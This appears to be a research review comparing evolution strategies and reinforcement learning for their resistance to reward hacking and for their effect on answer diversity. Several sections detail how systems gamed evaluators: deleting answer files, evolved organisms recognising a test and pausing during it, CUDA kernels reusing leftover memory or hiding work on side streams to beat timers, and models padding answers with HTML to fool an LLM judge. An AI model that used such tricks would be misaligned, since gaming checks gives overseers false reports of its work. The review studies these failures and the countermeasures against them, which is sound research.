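Chrabaszcz and colleagues identified the Q*bert exploit by watching the network play. The exploit was unreliable. The same network scored low in 22 of 30 test games that differed only in their opening moments, so its average of 263,242 combines those low scores with much higher ones from the other eight games. The bug was also hard to find. In the main comparison, they trained six networks on Q*bert, three with each of two versions of ES, and none of the other five averaged more than 17,000.

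Accounts differ on the type of flaw behind another exploit in the same game. The player learned to jump off the pyramid when an enemy was close behind, so that the enemy followed and died. Chrabaszcz and colleagues write that the player lost a life but earned enough points for a new one, so it could repeat the jump over and over. If so, the game worked as designed, but its points were a poor measure of good play. Lehman and colleagues write that the game failed to deduct a life, which would be a bug.

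ES and RL do not always train on the same score in these games, because RL systems sometimes clip each reward to between −1 and 1. Clipping makes a 500-point kill worth the same as a 25-point hop, instead of 20 times as much. Chrabaszcz and colleagues, who did not clip rewards, noticed that their players pursued large rewards, sometimes at the expense of a game's main aim. Some of the apparent difference between the methods may therefore come from the objective.

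### Interference with the evaluator

GenProg also evolved a program that interfered with its own evaluation. One experiment scored programs by how closely their output matched the correct output, which was stored in text files. After several generations, many candidates suddenly got perfect scores, but researchers found that they were still broken. One candidate had deleted the files, so the scoring program had nothing to compare outputs against and gave full marks to that candidate and others. In this and similar cases, researchers changed the fitness function or blocked certain behaviours, and GenProg then produced genuine repairs.

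A system may also learn to pass a test without changing how it behaves elsewhere. Charles Ofria wanted to study digital organisms whose replication rate could not improve. He measured each mutant in a separate test environment and eliminated it if it replicated faster than its parent. Replication rates eventually rose anyway, because the organisms had evolved to recognise the test by its fixed inputs and stop replicating during it.

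Ofria made the inputs random, like those in the normal environment. The organisms then performed the tasks that sped up replication, but only some of the time. An organism that performed them half the time had an even chance of passing the test and could still replicate faster afterwards. Ofria finally solved the problem by tracking replication in the normal environment and eliminating any organism that would have outpaced its ancestors.

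In February 2025 Sakana AI presented the AI CUDA Engineer. Language models write kernels in CUDA, Nvidia's system for programming its chips, and an evolutionary search builds on the fast ones. The system scored each kernel that passed a correctness check by its speed relative to PyTorch. The company claimed speedups of 10 to 100 times, but *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains* (2025) reports that outside analysts could not confirm them. Sakana then acknowledged that a memory flaw in its evaluator had sometimes let kernels skip the correctness check.

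Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab's *KernelBench v0.1* describes a common exploit. The evaluator runs the PyTorch code and then frees the memory that held the answer. The new kernel allocates memory for its own output, receives the same region and computes nothing. The evaluator then reads the correct answer left over from the first run. The kernel passes, and it runs in almost no time because it does no work.

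Sakana's researchers later built a stricter benchmark, which tests kernels on several input sizes and starting states. In *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization*, Lange, Sun and colleagues (2025) also re-examined 200 KernelBench tasks. Their evolutionary search achieved an average speedup of 3.13x over all 200 tasks, but 1.49x after they removed nearly 90 they considered exploitable. If both figures are simple averages, the average speedup on the removed tasks was about 5x.

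In one of these tasks, the last steps included softmax, which turns a list of numbers into proportions that add up to 1. The list contained only one number, so the result was always 1. An evolved kernel hard-coded that result and ran 124 times as fast as PyTorch. Many of the other removed tasks had inefficient PyTorch code, so the fall from 3.13 to 1.49 does not measure gaming alone.

Lange and colleagues also asked language models to check each kernel before running it. In tests on sets of 30 kernels, these checkers were right 73% to 82% of the time, accurate enough to help filter kernels but not to replace a sound evaluator. Even correct kernels for two simple operations lost performance on input sizes that the search had not used, although those for a more complex operation kept their advantage.

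In *CUDA-L1*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) used GRPO, a reinforcement learning method, to train a model on KernelBench tasks, with speed as the reward. The evaluator started and stopped its timer on the chip's main stream (queue of work). The model learned to send work to other streams, so the timer stopped before the work had finished. In the initial version, 82 of 250 kernels (32.8%) used this trick, and the overall speedup appeared to be 18-fold. Li and colleagues changed the timer to wait for every stream. Their final model achieved a mean speedup of 3.12-fold and a median of 1.42-fold.

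The model gamed the evaluator in other ways as well:

| What the code did | Why the score rose | Countermeasure |
|---|---|---|
| Returned a placeholder instead of an answer | The calculation ran during the correctness check, after the timer had stopped | Confirm that the output exists in memory before stopping the timer |
| Reduced the batch size or other task settings | There was less work to do | Tell the model to keep the settings unchanged |
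| Stored an answer and returned it for later inputs at the same memory address | The code skipped the calculation, and a few wrong answers fell within the permitted error | Tell the model not to reuse results |

GitHub users discovered the placeholder trick. Li and colleagues added a second model that inspects the code whenever the reward jumps, using the three most similar known exploits for reference. They also limited how much any one result could influence training. If one kernel in a group of eight is far faster than the rest, GRPO normally gives it an advantage of about 2.6, which they capped at 1.5. The cap slows the spread of an exploit but also weakens the signal from a genuine breakthrough.

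CUDA-L1 combines gradient-based training with selection much like that of an evolutionary system, because a program chooses earlier kernels to include in the prompts, along with their speeds. Gradient updates can reinforce an exploit, and prompts that include successful examples can also spread it.

Other systems have exploited the same timer flaw. *SOL-ExecBench* (2026), which introduces another kernel benchmark, reports that AI agents hid work on side streams and in background threads. The benchmark's evaluator checks for work on side streams, makes fresh copies of the inputs between runs, and runs submitted code in a separate process. The use of the same loophole by different systems suggests that the flaw mattered more than the optimiser. However, these systems all relied on language models that had probably learned about streams before the optimisation began. The Darwin Gödel Machine,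 an evolutionary system that rewrites its own code, also gamed its evaluation.

### Cheating rates of current models

In December 2026 the safety company Gray Swan launched its Frontier Hazard Tracker, which includes a test of how often AI agents cheat on tasks. Across 25 scenarios, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest rate, cheating in 0.8% of runs, and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash had the highest, at 62.8%, according to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 both cheated in 4.1% of runs, and xAI's Grok 4.7 in 50.9%.

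TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* quotes Gray Swan's explanation that models often learn this behaviour in training, when they earn a reward for passing a check without doing the task. But the tracker compares finished systems rather than optimisation methods. Developers normally train such models with gradients, but the models differ in their data, training tasks and safeguards. The nearly 80-fold range within this group shows how much results can vary under the same general method of optimisation.

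Small differences in tracker scores can come from a single scenario. A model that always cheated in one of the 25 scenarios and never in the others would score 4%, so one scenario could account for the gap between GPT-6.2 Astra and the two Claude models.

Which model cheats least also depends on the test. IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’* reports that Opus 5.5 had the lowest cheating rate, 11%, on CheatBench, a benchmark from the nonprofit Center for AI Safety. Muse Spark 1.3 came second at 39%, while Gemini and DeepSeek reached 75% and Grok 78%. On Gray Swan's tracker, Opus 5.5 also cheated much less than Grok, but four OpenAI models had lower rates than Opus 5.5.

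### Why incident counts cannot rank the methods

Developers train most deployed models with gradients and use RL far more than evolutionary search, so RL would produce more reported incidents even if it were no more prone to gaming. Suppose developers carry out 1,000 RL runs and 20 evolutionary runs, and 10% of each involve gaming. There would then be 100 incidents for RL and two for evolution. Developers rarely publish how many training runs they carry out, so outsiders cannot calculate how often each method leads to gaming.

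The evolutionary record is also selective. Lehman and colleagues asked researchers for surprising anecdotes, received 90 submissions and published 32 stories as a "greatest hits" collection, which left out uneventful runs by design. They say most such stories had never been published, because researchers saw the exploits as obstacles and simply fixed the bugs. Teams that train models with RL have the same reasons to leave minor exploits out of their papers.

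Large exploits are also easier to catch. Researchers are likely to check an 18-fold speedup or a nearly perfect landing in the first few generations, but they may not notice when a kernel appears 5% faster than it is. If one method tended to find smaller exploits, it would therefore appear to game its objective less often than it did.

Researchers do not always agree on what counts as gaming. One KernelBench task multiplies an N × N diagonal matrix, whose entries off the diagonal are all zero, by an N × M matrix. The PyTorch code carries out the full multiplication, which takes N²M steps. Multiplying each row of the second matrix by the matching diagonal entry gives the same answer in NM steps.

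Evolutionary search found this shortcut in the study by Lange and colleagues, who list the resulting code, which ran 51 times as fast as PyTorch, as an example of cheating. The RL model trained by Li and colleagues used the same shortcut to produce code that ran 64 times as fast, and they present it as a success. Counting incidents by each team's own judgement would therefore give one for evolution and none for RL.

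Even with an agreed definition, the number of cases depends on what counts as one case. When one GenProg candidate deleted the answer files, that could count as a single case or as a separate case for each program that received a perfect score. The Q*bert bug dominated one of three training runs with the older version of ES, but only 8 of the 30 test games played by the network from that run.

The tasks also differ, since many of the evolutionary cases involve small networks and programs in simulators, while the recent RL cases involve large language models writing code. A language model can use what it learned about timers and memory in earlier training to find a flaw, whereas random variation has to find one by chance.

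A fair comparison would use the same starting model, flawed objective and budget for both methods, with a definition of gaming set in advance. *Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents* offers a way to detect gaming. Agents improve code against a score they can see, and researchers then evaluate the code on separate tasks hidden from the agents. If only the visible score improves, the agents have either gamed it or overfitted to it. The experiment by Qiu and colleagues on concise answers is the closest to a fair comparison of ES and GRPO.

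## Whether evolutionary search is harder to game

The idea that evolution strategies (ES) are harder to game than reinforcement learning (RL) comes mainly from one small experiment, in which Qiu and colleagues trained a language model to give short answers. They say one advantage of ES is that it is less prone to reward hacking, and offer two explanations.

### The experiment on concise answers

Qiu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 7B with a reward that depended only on length, measured in characters:

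R = −|length of the response − length of the shortest correct answer|

They used two training prompts. One asked for 3 + 5, with "8" as the reference answer. The other asked whether penguins can fly if all birds can fly and penguins are birds, with "No" as the reference answer. (The premises actually imply "Yes", which would lose a point for its extra letter.)

The reward does not depend on whether an answer is correct. For the first prompt, "8", "7" and "%" all get the maximum reward, so gaming scores the same as answering properly. The experiment therefore tests which of several equally rewarded solutions each method reaches, not whether ES resists an exploit that scores higher than answering properly.

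Each run lasted 1,000 steps and used 60,000 responses, with 30 responses to each prompt at every step. Qiu and colleagues tried three perturbation scales (σ) for ES and 11 weights for GRPO's KL penalty, from 0 to 1, and ran each setting with four random seeds. They tested the models on eight other questions, such as the capital of France, and sampled 20 responses to each.

With a KL penalty of 0 or 0.01, GRPO sometimes produced short strings of nonsense symbols. No ES run did, although ES had no KL penalty. The table covers the settings with an average reward above 0.85, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match in length and 0 is a miss by 2,000 characters. It gives means and standard deviations over the runs:

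| Method | Reward | KL divergence from the original model | Gaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO, KL penalty 0 | 0.867 ± 0.054 | 0.861 ± 0.614 | In some runs |
| GRPO, KL penalty 0.01 | 0.871 ± 0.060 | 1.354 ± 0.873 | In some runs |
| GRPO, KL penalty 0.0167 | 0.911 ± 0.038 | 1.591 ± 0.811 | None |
| GRPO, KL penalty 0.0464 | 0.881 ± 0.062 | 1.384 ± 1.187 | None |
| ES, σ = 0.001 | 0.889 ± 0.004 | 0.274 ± 0.096 | None |
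| ES, σ = 0.0015 | 0.919 ± 0.008 | 0.813 ± 0.212 | None |

Qiu and colleagues left the gamed runs out of these figures, so the first two rows cover only the GRPO runs that did not game the reward. The table does not give the number of gamed runs, but it was probably one or two of the four at each of these settings, because a standard deviation requires at least two runs. Leaving them out may explain why GRPO appears to have diverged less without a penalty than with one.

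The KL penalty can distinguish between solutions that earn the same reward. Suppose the original model answers the first prompt with a bare "8" in 5% of responses and with a bare "%" in one response in a million. A model that always writes "8" then has a KL divergence of 3.0 nats on that prompt, while one that always writes "%" has 13.8. This difference probably explains why larger penalties stopped the gaming.

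### What the experiment did not control

The experiment used one model, one reward and ten prompts. Even if none of the 12 ES runs gamed the reward, the true rate of gaming could be as high as 22% (at 95% confidence). If ES led to gaming in a quarter of runs, as GRPO may have done, there would be about a 3% chance of seeing none in 12 runs. But the four runs with the smallest perturbations raised the reward too little to appear in the table, and the chance of seeing none in the other eight is 10%.

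GRPO gamed the reward only at a learning rate of 0.000005 with a KL penalty of 0 or 0.01, the only settings at which its rewards peaked near the maximum. At learning rates of 0.000002 and 0.000003, its rewards stayed close to those of the original model. ES rewards also peaked near the maximum, but without any gaming, which is the best evidence in favour of ES.

Both methods had room to improve on the test questions. A reward of 0.889 means responses missed the target length by an average of 222 characters. The answer "The capital of France is Paris." is only 26 characters too long and would score 0.987, so some responses must have been much longer. Further training might have changed how often either method gamed the reward.

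ES also had about half the KL divergence of GRPO at similar rewards (0.919 and 0.911). A forum post, *Replacing RL w/ Parameter-based Evolutionary Strategies*, uses "less reward hacking" to mean this closeness to the original model. But low divergence does not prove that answers are honest, and a few short questions cannot show how much a model has changed elsewhere. In experiments on other tasks, Abdi and colleagues found that ES damaged existing abilities.

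### How easily each method finds an odd token

Qiu and colleagues' first explanation is that RL explores one token at a time, which makes it more likely to find a single token that games the reward. If the original model wrote "%" and stopped in one of every 10,000 responses, and that rate stayed the same during training, a GRPO run of 60,000 responses would almost certainly include at least one such response. If the other 29 responses in its group were all equally long, the short one would get an advantage of 5.4, and training would make it much more likely.

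ES used greedy decoding, so a perturbed model would write "%" only if that were its most probable first token. If the usual first token has a probability of 0.9 and "%" has a probability of 0.0001, the noise would have to make "%" 9,000 times more likely relative to that token.

However, GRPO can also find the correct short answer. If the original model writes a bare "8" once in 100 responses, GRPO will at first sample it 100 times as often as "%", and both earn the same reward. GRPO should then usually settle on "8", which fits the finding that it gamed the reward only in some runs.

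The explanation also depends on how the methods decode responses. Running ES with sampled responses, or GRPO at a low sampling temperature, would help separate the effects of weight noise and greedy decoding. *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* (Liu, Mou and colleagues, 2026) tested a lower temperature in RL on a different task, in which a model looks for high-scoring strategies under simulated regulations. In three of these simulations, lowering the temperature to 0.3 reduced the share of known loopholes the model found from 70% to 57%, so gaming remained common.

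A method does not need luck to find an exploit that is already common. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) used GRPO to train models that already often gave wrong answers which the scoring program accepted. After only 320 training responses, the acceptance rate had risen from 69.5% to 99.4%, while the share of correct answers had fallen from 30.5% to 2.2%. The same changes occurred with all five random seeds. The experiment did not include ES, but ES would probably face the same problem, since any perturbation that made accepted wrong answers more frequent would raise the score. ES can also find rare exploits, as the Q*bert bug showed.

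### Solutions whose neighbours also score well

Qiu and colleagues' other explanation is that ES maximises the average score of many perturbed copies of a model, and a solution that games the reward usually has few high-scoring neighbours. They base this on Lehman and colleagues' finding that networks trained by ES on a walking task withstood weight noise better than those trained by a genetic algorithm or by TRPO.

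Lehman and colleagues took ten networks of about 167,000 weights from each method and perturbed each network 1,000 times with σ = 0.02, the scale ES had used in training. They measured a network's robustness as the median score of its perturbed copies divided by its original score.

The genetic algorithm's networks were less robust than TRPO's, even under the much smaller noise used in the genetic algorithm's training. The study compared only networks that could walk competently, so it does not show whether solutions that game the objective are more fragile than solutions that achieve it as intended.

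A one-dimensional example shows when averaging can protect against gaming. Suppose the score has a bell-shaped peak of height h and width w, so that at a distance x from its centre it is h·e^(−x²/2w²). Averaging over normally distributed noise of scale σ reduces the height at the centre to

h·w / √(w² + σ²)

| Peak | Height | Width | Smoothed height, σ = 1 | Smoothed height, σ = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
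| Honest | 5 | 3 | 4.7 | 5.0 |
| Narrow gaming peak | 10 | 0.1 | 1.0 | 10.0 |
| Broad gaming peak | 10 | 3 | 9.5 | 10.0 |

With σ = 1, the honest peak has a smoothed height of 4.7, compared with 1.0 for the narrow gaming peak, although its true height is only half as great. If the gaming peak is as broad as the honest one, its smoothed height is 9.5. The gaming peak has the greater smoothed height at any width above 0.54, which is less than a fifth of the honest peak's width. Smoothing therefore protects only against fragile exploits, and with σ = 0.01 it does not protect against the narrow one either.

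Differences in width matter more when more weights affect the score, because each weight lowers the narrower peak by a larger factor. In one dimension, a gaming peak of height 10 and width 1 is reduced to 7.1, still higher than the honest peak at 4.7. With the same widths in three dimensions, the gaming peak falls to 3.5 and the honest peak is higher, at 4.3. The same effect penalises honest solutions when they are narrower. In another test by Lehman and colleagues, the score rose along a path that steadily narrowed. ES with a large σ stopped partway, while ordinary gradient ascent reached the end.

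The protection comes from the size of the perturbations and is not unique to ES. *Evolution Strategies Converges to Finite Differences* (2020) compares ES with a finite-difference method that multiplies each perturbation by the change in score it causes. The two gradient estimates differ only by the current score times the average perturbation, a term that approaches zero as the population grows. Both methods therefore smooth the objective if they use large perturbations.

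Qiu and colleagues say that ES optimises a distribution of solutions while RL optimises a single solution, but RL also maximises an average, taken over the responses that one model samples. As RL makes the model more confident, those responses vary less, until it may write the same exploit almost every time. ES, by contrast, keeps σ fixed, so it keeps testing weights at the same distance from the current model.

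Even so, ES does not always end at a model whose close variants score as well. By the end of Dailey and colleagues' Sudoku run, almost every perturbed copy scored worse than the trained model.

A direct test would add noise with σ = 0.001 to the weights of the GRPO models that learned to write symbols, then measure their rewards again. If the rewards stayed high, smoothing could not explain why ES avoided these solutions. They might well stay high, because a perturbation that replaces one symbol with another changes neither the length nor the reward.

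### Penalising steep rewards in gradient-based training

In *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) tested whether gamed rewards tend to have sharp peaks. They reasoned that true quality should change only gradually between similar responses, so a reward that jumps between two nearly identical responses is probably wrong about at least one of them.

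They trained models with RL and subtracted a penalty proportional to the squared length of the gradient, which steers training towards flatter regions. They estimated the penalty's gradient by comparing the policy gradient at the current weights with the gradient a small step away.

In one experiment, models solved GSM8K mathematics problems and a 1.5-billion-weight language model judged their answers. The judge saw the correct answer and gave each response a score from 1 to 5. Ackermann and colleagues then measured the models' true accuracy (%):

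| Training | 0.5 billion weights | 1.5 billion weights |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.0 | 37.5 |
| RL without a penalty | 20.7 | 1.9 |
| RL with a KL penalty | 24.2 | 55.5 |
| RL with a gradient penalty | 41.0 | 67.8 |

Training the larger model without a penalty almost eliminated its ability to give correct answers. When Ackermann and colleagues trained the smaller model without a penalty, it added excessive brackets and HTML tags, which fooled the judge. The gradient norm increased as the gaming began.

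In a summarisation experiment, they also measured sharpness in a way that resembles ES, by adding 32 random perturbations to a model's weights and recording the largest fall in reward. During training, this sharpness and the reward model's error tended to fall together when the gradient shrank.

These results support the idea that avoiding sharp peaks can reduce gaming, but they also show that gradient-based training can avoid them. Ackermann and colleagues warn that a flawed reward could also have flat peaks, in which case their penalty could encourage gaming, though they did not see this happen. The same risk would apply to ES.

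### Evidence from other tasks

Nobody appears to have published a replication of the experiment on concise answers, or a comparison of how often ES and RL lead to gaming when a learned reward model supplies the score or when the task is to write code. Qiu and colleagues later added mathematics, Sudoku and visual puzzles to their experiments, but they measured performance on these tasks, not gaming.

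Liu and colleagues compared RL with evolutionary search, although their search evolved text instead of weights. They built 72 simulated sets of rules, of which 32 came from real regulations whose loopholes authorities or companies had later closed. In each simulation, one model wrote strategies and another scored the results. When a strategy exploited a loophole, a new rule closed it and the search continued.

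In the airline simulation, for example, the reward was higher for cheaper travel. RL found a strategy that included booking a connecting flight and skipping the last leg, which can cost less than a direct ticket. The full strategy matched nine of the ten loopholes that later amendments had closed.

RL used Dr. GRPO to train a model with 30 billion weights. The evolutionary method, EvoPrompt, had a language model combine and alter earlier strategies, with the same number of attempts. Best-of-n sampled the same number of strategies from the untrained model. The shares of known loopholes that each method found were:

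| Rules | RL (%) | EvoPrompt (%) | Best-of-n (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real regulations | 61.25 | 53.44 | 53.75 |
| Invented rules | 51.95 | 52.39 | 44.15 |
| The same invented rules in fictional worlds | 52.10 | 59.49 | 60.60 |

RL found more loopholes than EvoPrompt in the real regulations, and 90.85% of its strategies there matched a known loophole, compared with 78.73% for EvoPrompt. But the two methods were about equal on the invented rules, and EvoPrompt was ahead in the fictional worlds. Even on the real regulations, RL's first strategy matched 44% of the known loopholes on average, against 43% for EvoPrompt's, and RL pulled ahead only as the search continued. These results do not show that evolutionary search is consistently harder to game.

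Neither of Qiu and colleagues' explanations applies to systems that evolve programs. A language model writes the changes, so it can propose a sophisticated exploit in one step, and the search can keep a high-scoring program even if small changes would break it. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* reports that gaming was frequent in experiments with AlphaEvolve, even after an AI critic had checked each task for common loopholes. One user found that AlphaEvolve had created a new type of list and redefined its length.

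## What training does to the range of answers and to other abilities

Two models can earn the same score in training but differ in the range of answers they give and in how well they do other tasks. Range matters when someone can sample many answers and check them, as in mathematics and programming, because one correct answer is enough. Most of the evidence suggests evolution strategies (ES) preserve more range than reinforcement learning (RL), though often by a small margin. ES with small populations have more often worsened performance on tasks outside the training.

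### Entropy collapse

RL tends to concentrate a language model's output distribution on fewer and fewer responses, which researchers call entropy collapse. Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, measured it in 11 base models with 0.5 to 32 billion weights. They trained the models on mathematics and code for 2,400 gradient steps, without a KL penalty or an entropy bonus. On average, 73% of the fall in entropy and 76% of the gain in accuracy came in the first 200 steps. By step 800, the figures were 94% and 93%.

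Accuracy R and the average entropy per token H followed a simple curve:

R = b − a·e^H

The constants a and b depend on the model and the training data. Replacing GRPO with two other RL algorithms did not change the curve. Accuracy peaks at b − a, when the entropy is zero. If a were 20 points, for example, lowering the entropy from 0.5 to 0.05 nats would raise accuracy by 12 points, and lowering it from 0.05 to zero would add one more. For the Qwen2.5 models, Cui and colleagues fitted the curve to the first 36 steps and predicted the final accuracy with a typical error of 0.5 points in mathematics and 1.9 in code.

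Two quantities that both change fast and then level off will often fit a simple curve, so the fit does not prove that a lack of entropy stops the improvement. Cui and colleagues also warn that the pattern may not be universal, because other teams saw different behaviour with other models and data.

Their explanation of the fall starts from a single choice of token. The model gives each token a a number z, its logit, and softmax turns the logits into probabilities. If training changes the logits by small amounts Δz, each probability changes by p(Δz − mean Δz). Substituting this into the formula for entropy gives

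ΔH ≈ −Cov(log p, Δz)

where the covariance is taken over tokens drawn from the model itself. The policy gradient changes each logit by ηpA on average, where η is the step size and A the token's advantage. Therefore

ΔH ≈ −η Cov(log p, pA)

Entropy falls when the tokens the model already favours also score well. Suppose a model gives one answer 90% of the time and another 10%. If the common answer is correct, the covariance is 0.036, so a step with η = 1 lowers the entropy by about 0.036 nats, from 0.325. If the rare answer is correct, the covariance is negative and the entropy rises by the same amount. Language models are right more often when they are confident, and Cui and colleagues found that the covariance stayed mostly positive throughout training.

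Some loss of entropy is harmless, since a model's answers become less varied when it stops giving wrong ones. But the policy gradient also narrows the choice among correct answers. Suppose a model gives correct answer A 60% of the time, correct answer B 30%, and a wrong answer 10%. A and B earn the same reward, so both have an advantage of 0.1, but the model samples A twice as often, so A's logit rises by 0.06 and B's by 0.03. If training follows the exact gradient until the wrong answer is down to 0.1%, A ends up about ten times as common as B.

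### Pass@k under ES and RL

In *Beyond the Best Guess*, Hayes, Meyerson and colleagues tested whether ES avoids this narrowing. They trained six Qwen models with 1.5 to 8 billion weights on GSM8K, separately with ES and with RL. RL usually scored higher on a single answer, the two methods were about equal at k = 2, and ES scored higher beyond that, by a margin that grew with k. For the three Qwen2.5 models, even the untrained model outscored the RL version at large k, but it did not outscore the ES version.

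*Beyond the Best Guess* also compares models of 7, 14 and 32 billion weights, trained with ES on the MATH data, with OatZero and SimpleRL-Zoo, RL models published by other teams. ES again had the higher pass@k in the comparisons the paper highlights. These results are weaker evidence than the GSM8K runs because the other teams chose their own training set-ups. Cognizant, whose laboratory did the work, says in a post with the same title that on some combinations of model and benchmark the methods were competitive and ES did not clearly win at every k.

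A model could keep its range simply by learning very little. To check this, Hayes and colleagues counted the problems that the 7-billion-weight model gained and lost during training:

| Benchmark | ES gained | ES lost | RL gained | RL lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | 6 | 3 | 3 | 17 |
| OlympiadBench | 56 | 15 | 33 | 49 |
| Minerva | 22 | 6 | 16 | 40 |

ES gained more problems than RL on every benchmark, so it had learned something. A problem counted as lost may still be solvable. For example, if training lowers the chance of a correct answer on each attempt from 2% to 0.5%, the chance of at least one correct answer in 128 attempts falls from 92% to 47%.

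On more than a quarter of the problems it lost, the RL model also gave nearly the same wrong answer every time, while the ES model's answers varied more. This affects majority voting, which picks the most common of k answers and needs no checker. As k grew, ES overtook RL at majority voting on all three benchmarks, and RL did worse than the untrained model on two of them.

Hayes and colleagues sampled every model at the same temperature, 0.6. An RL model starts with a sharper distribution, so a higher temperature might recover some of its lost range while somewhat reducing single-answer accuracy.

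### A comparison at matched computation

Ba and colleagues, who work outside Cognizant, compared ES and GRPO with the same amount of computation. They trained a 1.5-billion-weight reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, for one pass through DeepScaleR, a set of mathematics problems. The table shows the average accuracy (%) over four mathematics benchmarks. In the last two rows, each method had half of the training.

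| Training | pass@1 | pass@16 | pass@32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.7 | 73.5 | 77.4 |
| GRPO | 52.9 | 74.7 | 78.0 |
| ES | 49.9 | 75.0 | 78.9 |
| ES, then GRPO | 52.3 | 75.8 | 79.2 |
| GRPO, then ES | 51.6 | 76.2 | 78.2 |

ES leads GRPO by 0.9 points at pass@32 and trails it by 3.0 at pass@1. Three of the benchmarks have only 30 or 40 problems, and the two methods differ by one problem at pass@32 on each, with ES ahead on two and GRPO on the third. On MATH500, the fourth and more informative benchmark, ES solved 98.2% of the problems within 32 attempts and GRPO 96.8%, a difference of seven problems.

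ES also gained less than half as much as GRPO at pass@1, so here it may have kept its range of answers partly by learning less. Stopping GRPO early, when its pass@1 reached 49.9%, would have helped test this.

In a second experiment, Ba and colleagues trained three other models on GSM8K and tested each on six tasks. These are the averages (%):

| Model | Measure | Before | GRPO | ES |
|---|---|---|---|---|
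| Qwen2.5 1.5B | pass@1 | 41.0 | 42.9 | 41.5 |
| | pass@32 | 80.2 | 79.9 | 80.9 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | pass@1 | 44.1 | 47.1 | 45.9 |
| | pass@32 | 78.6 | 77.0 | 80.4 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | pass@1 | 60.1 | 61.0 | 59.6 |
| | pass@32 | 83.0 | 81.5 | 83.1 |

GRPO fell below the untrained model at both pass@16 and pass@32 in 15 of the 18 combinations of model and task, which is good evidence that it narrows the range of answers. The gains from ES are less convincing. On Qwen2.5 7B, ES lowered average pass@1 by half a point and accuracy on GSM8K, the training task, from 91.8% to 91.0%. But Hayes and colleagues trained the same model on the same data and report that ES improves single answers as well.

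Guessing can also raise some of the pass@32 scores. GPQA, one of the six tasks, consists of science questions with four options. A model that picked at random would score 25% at pass@1 and more than 99.9% at pass@32, and no model in the study matched that pass@32 score. On Llama 3.2 3B, ES has its largest pass@32 lead over GRPO on GPQA, 95.5% against 88.4%. Some of that lead may come from more varied guesses.

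On the reasoning model, ES followed by GRPO kept most of GRPO's gain in pass@1 and had the highest pass@32 of all. But on Llama 3.2 3B, the same sequence ended with a pass@32 of 76.5%, below both GRPO alone and the untrained model.

### Why ES might keep more of the range

Greedy decoding could explain part of the difference. In the one-weight example from the first section, ES with greedy decoding stopped once the correct answer was the most probable, while RL continued to raise that answer's probability. Hayes and colleagues used the ES code from Qiu and colleagues, who decoded greedily. If greedy decoding is a cause, training ES on sampled answers would narrow the range more, but neither team reports that comparison.

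Hayes and colleagues instead credit the smoothing of the objective, which they expect to favour weights that support a broader set of solutions.

Ba and colleagues give a mathematical argument based on differences between the perturbed copies. Suppose one copy solves a problem 90% of the time and another 10%. Taking one answer from each gives a 91% chance of at least one correct answer, while taking two from a single model that succeeds 50% of the time, the copies' average, gives 75%. However, the user gets the updated model, not the copies.

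Ba and colleagues prove that the advantage carries over to that model if its success rates are close enough to those of a reward-weighted mixture of the copies. The condition is very strict. For a one-point advantage at k = 32, the KL divergence between the two sets of success rates must average less than 0.0000002 nats. The proof shows that ES can improve pass@k, but not that this happened in the experiments.

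### RL methods that preserve variety

A small number of tokens account for much of the covariance in the formula, so limiting their influence may slow the collapse within RL. Cui and colleagues proposed two methods for doing this. Clip-Cov ignores the gradient from a few of these tokens, and KL-Cov applies a KL penalty to the ones with the highest covariance.

PPO's standard clipping also affects entropy. With an upper limit of 1.2 on the probability ratio, clipping removes the incentive to raise a promising token's probability beyond 1.2% if it started at 1%, while a token that started at 90% can never reach the limit because its probability would have to exceed 100%. *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) proves that, under certain conditions with random rewards, the upper limit lowers entropy and the lower limit raises it. In experiments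 on mathematics, tuning the two limits prevented entropy collapse and improved pass@k.

The results that Cui and colleagues list in verl's *Recipe* (2025), a guide to running their code, include a version with a higher upper limit. The figures are average accuracies (%) on seven mathematics benchmarks:

| Method | Qwen2.5 7B | Qwen2.5 32B |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 38.6 | 45.8 |
| GRPO with a higher upper limit | 38.8 | 47.2 |
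| Clip-Cov | 40.4 | 50.3 |
| KL-Cov | 40.6 | 52.2 |

When GRPO's entropy levelled off, KL-Cov's was still more than ten times as high. These results suggest that preserving entropy can improve accuracy as well as the range of answers, at least in long runs on larger models.

A plain entropy bonus is harder to use. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical account of RL training, reports that no setting of the bonus was stable because it raised the entropy of every token, while only some tokens caused the collapse. Clip-Cov kept entropy within a steady band in the same project. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) includes another remedy among its baselines, which adjusts the size of the bonus during training to keep entropy above a chosen level.

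More entropy does not always help. *Not All Entropy Is Equal* (2026) compares several of these methods on models with 3 and 7 billion weights. One variant, GTPO, drove entropy close to zero early in training, yet the 7-billion-weight model trained with it solved 71.0% of MATH500 with greedy decoding. With Clip-Cov, the larger model's accuracy fell from 60.8% at step 3,600 to 0.2% at step 4,000, as its responses grew to the length limit and stopped containing a final answer in the required format.

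In the same study, the range of answers varied between RL methods. At 7 billion weights, DAPO, a relative of GRPO, had the highest greedy accuracy on MATH500, 77.2%. But it solved 92.6% of the problems within 64 attempts, compared with 94.0% for KL-Cov and 94.8% for a variant called EP-GRPO. That 2.2-point spread is larger than the 1.4-point gap between ES and GRPO on MATH500 in Ba and colleagues' experiment, although the models and the number of attempts differ.

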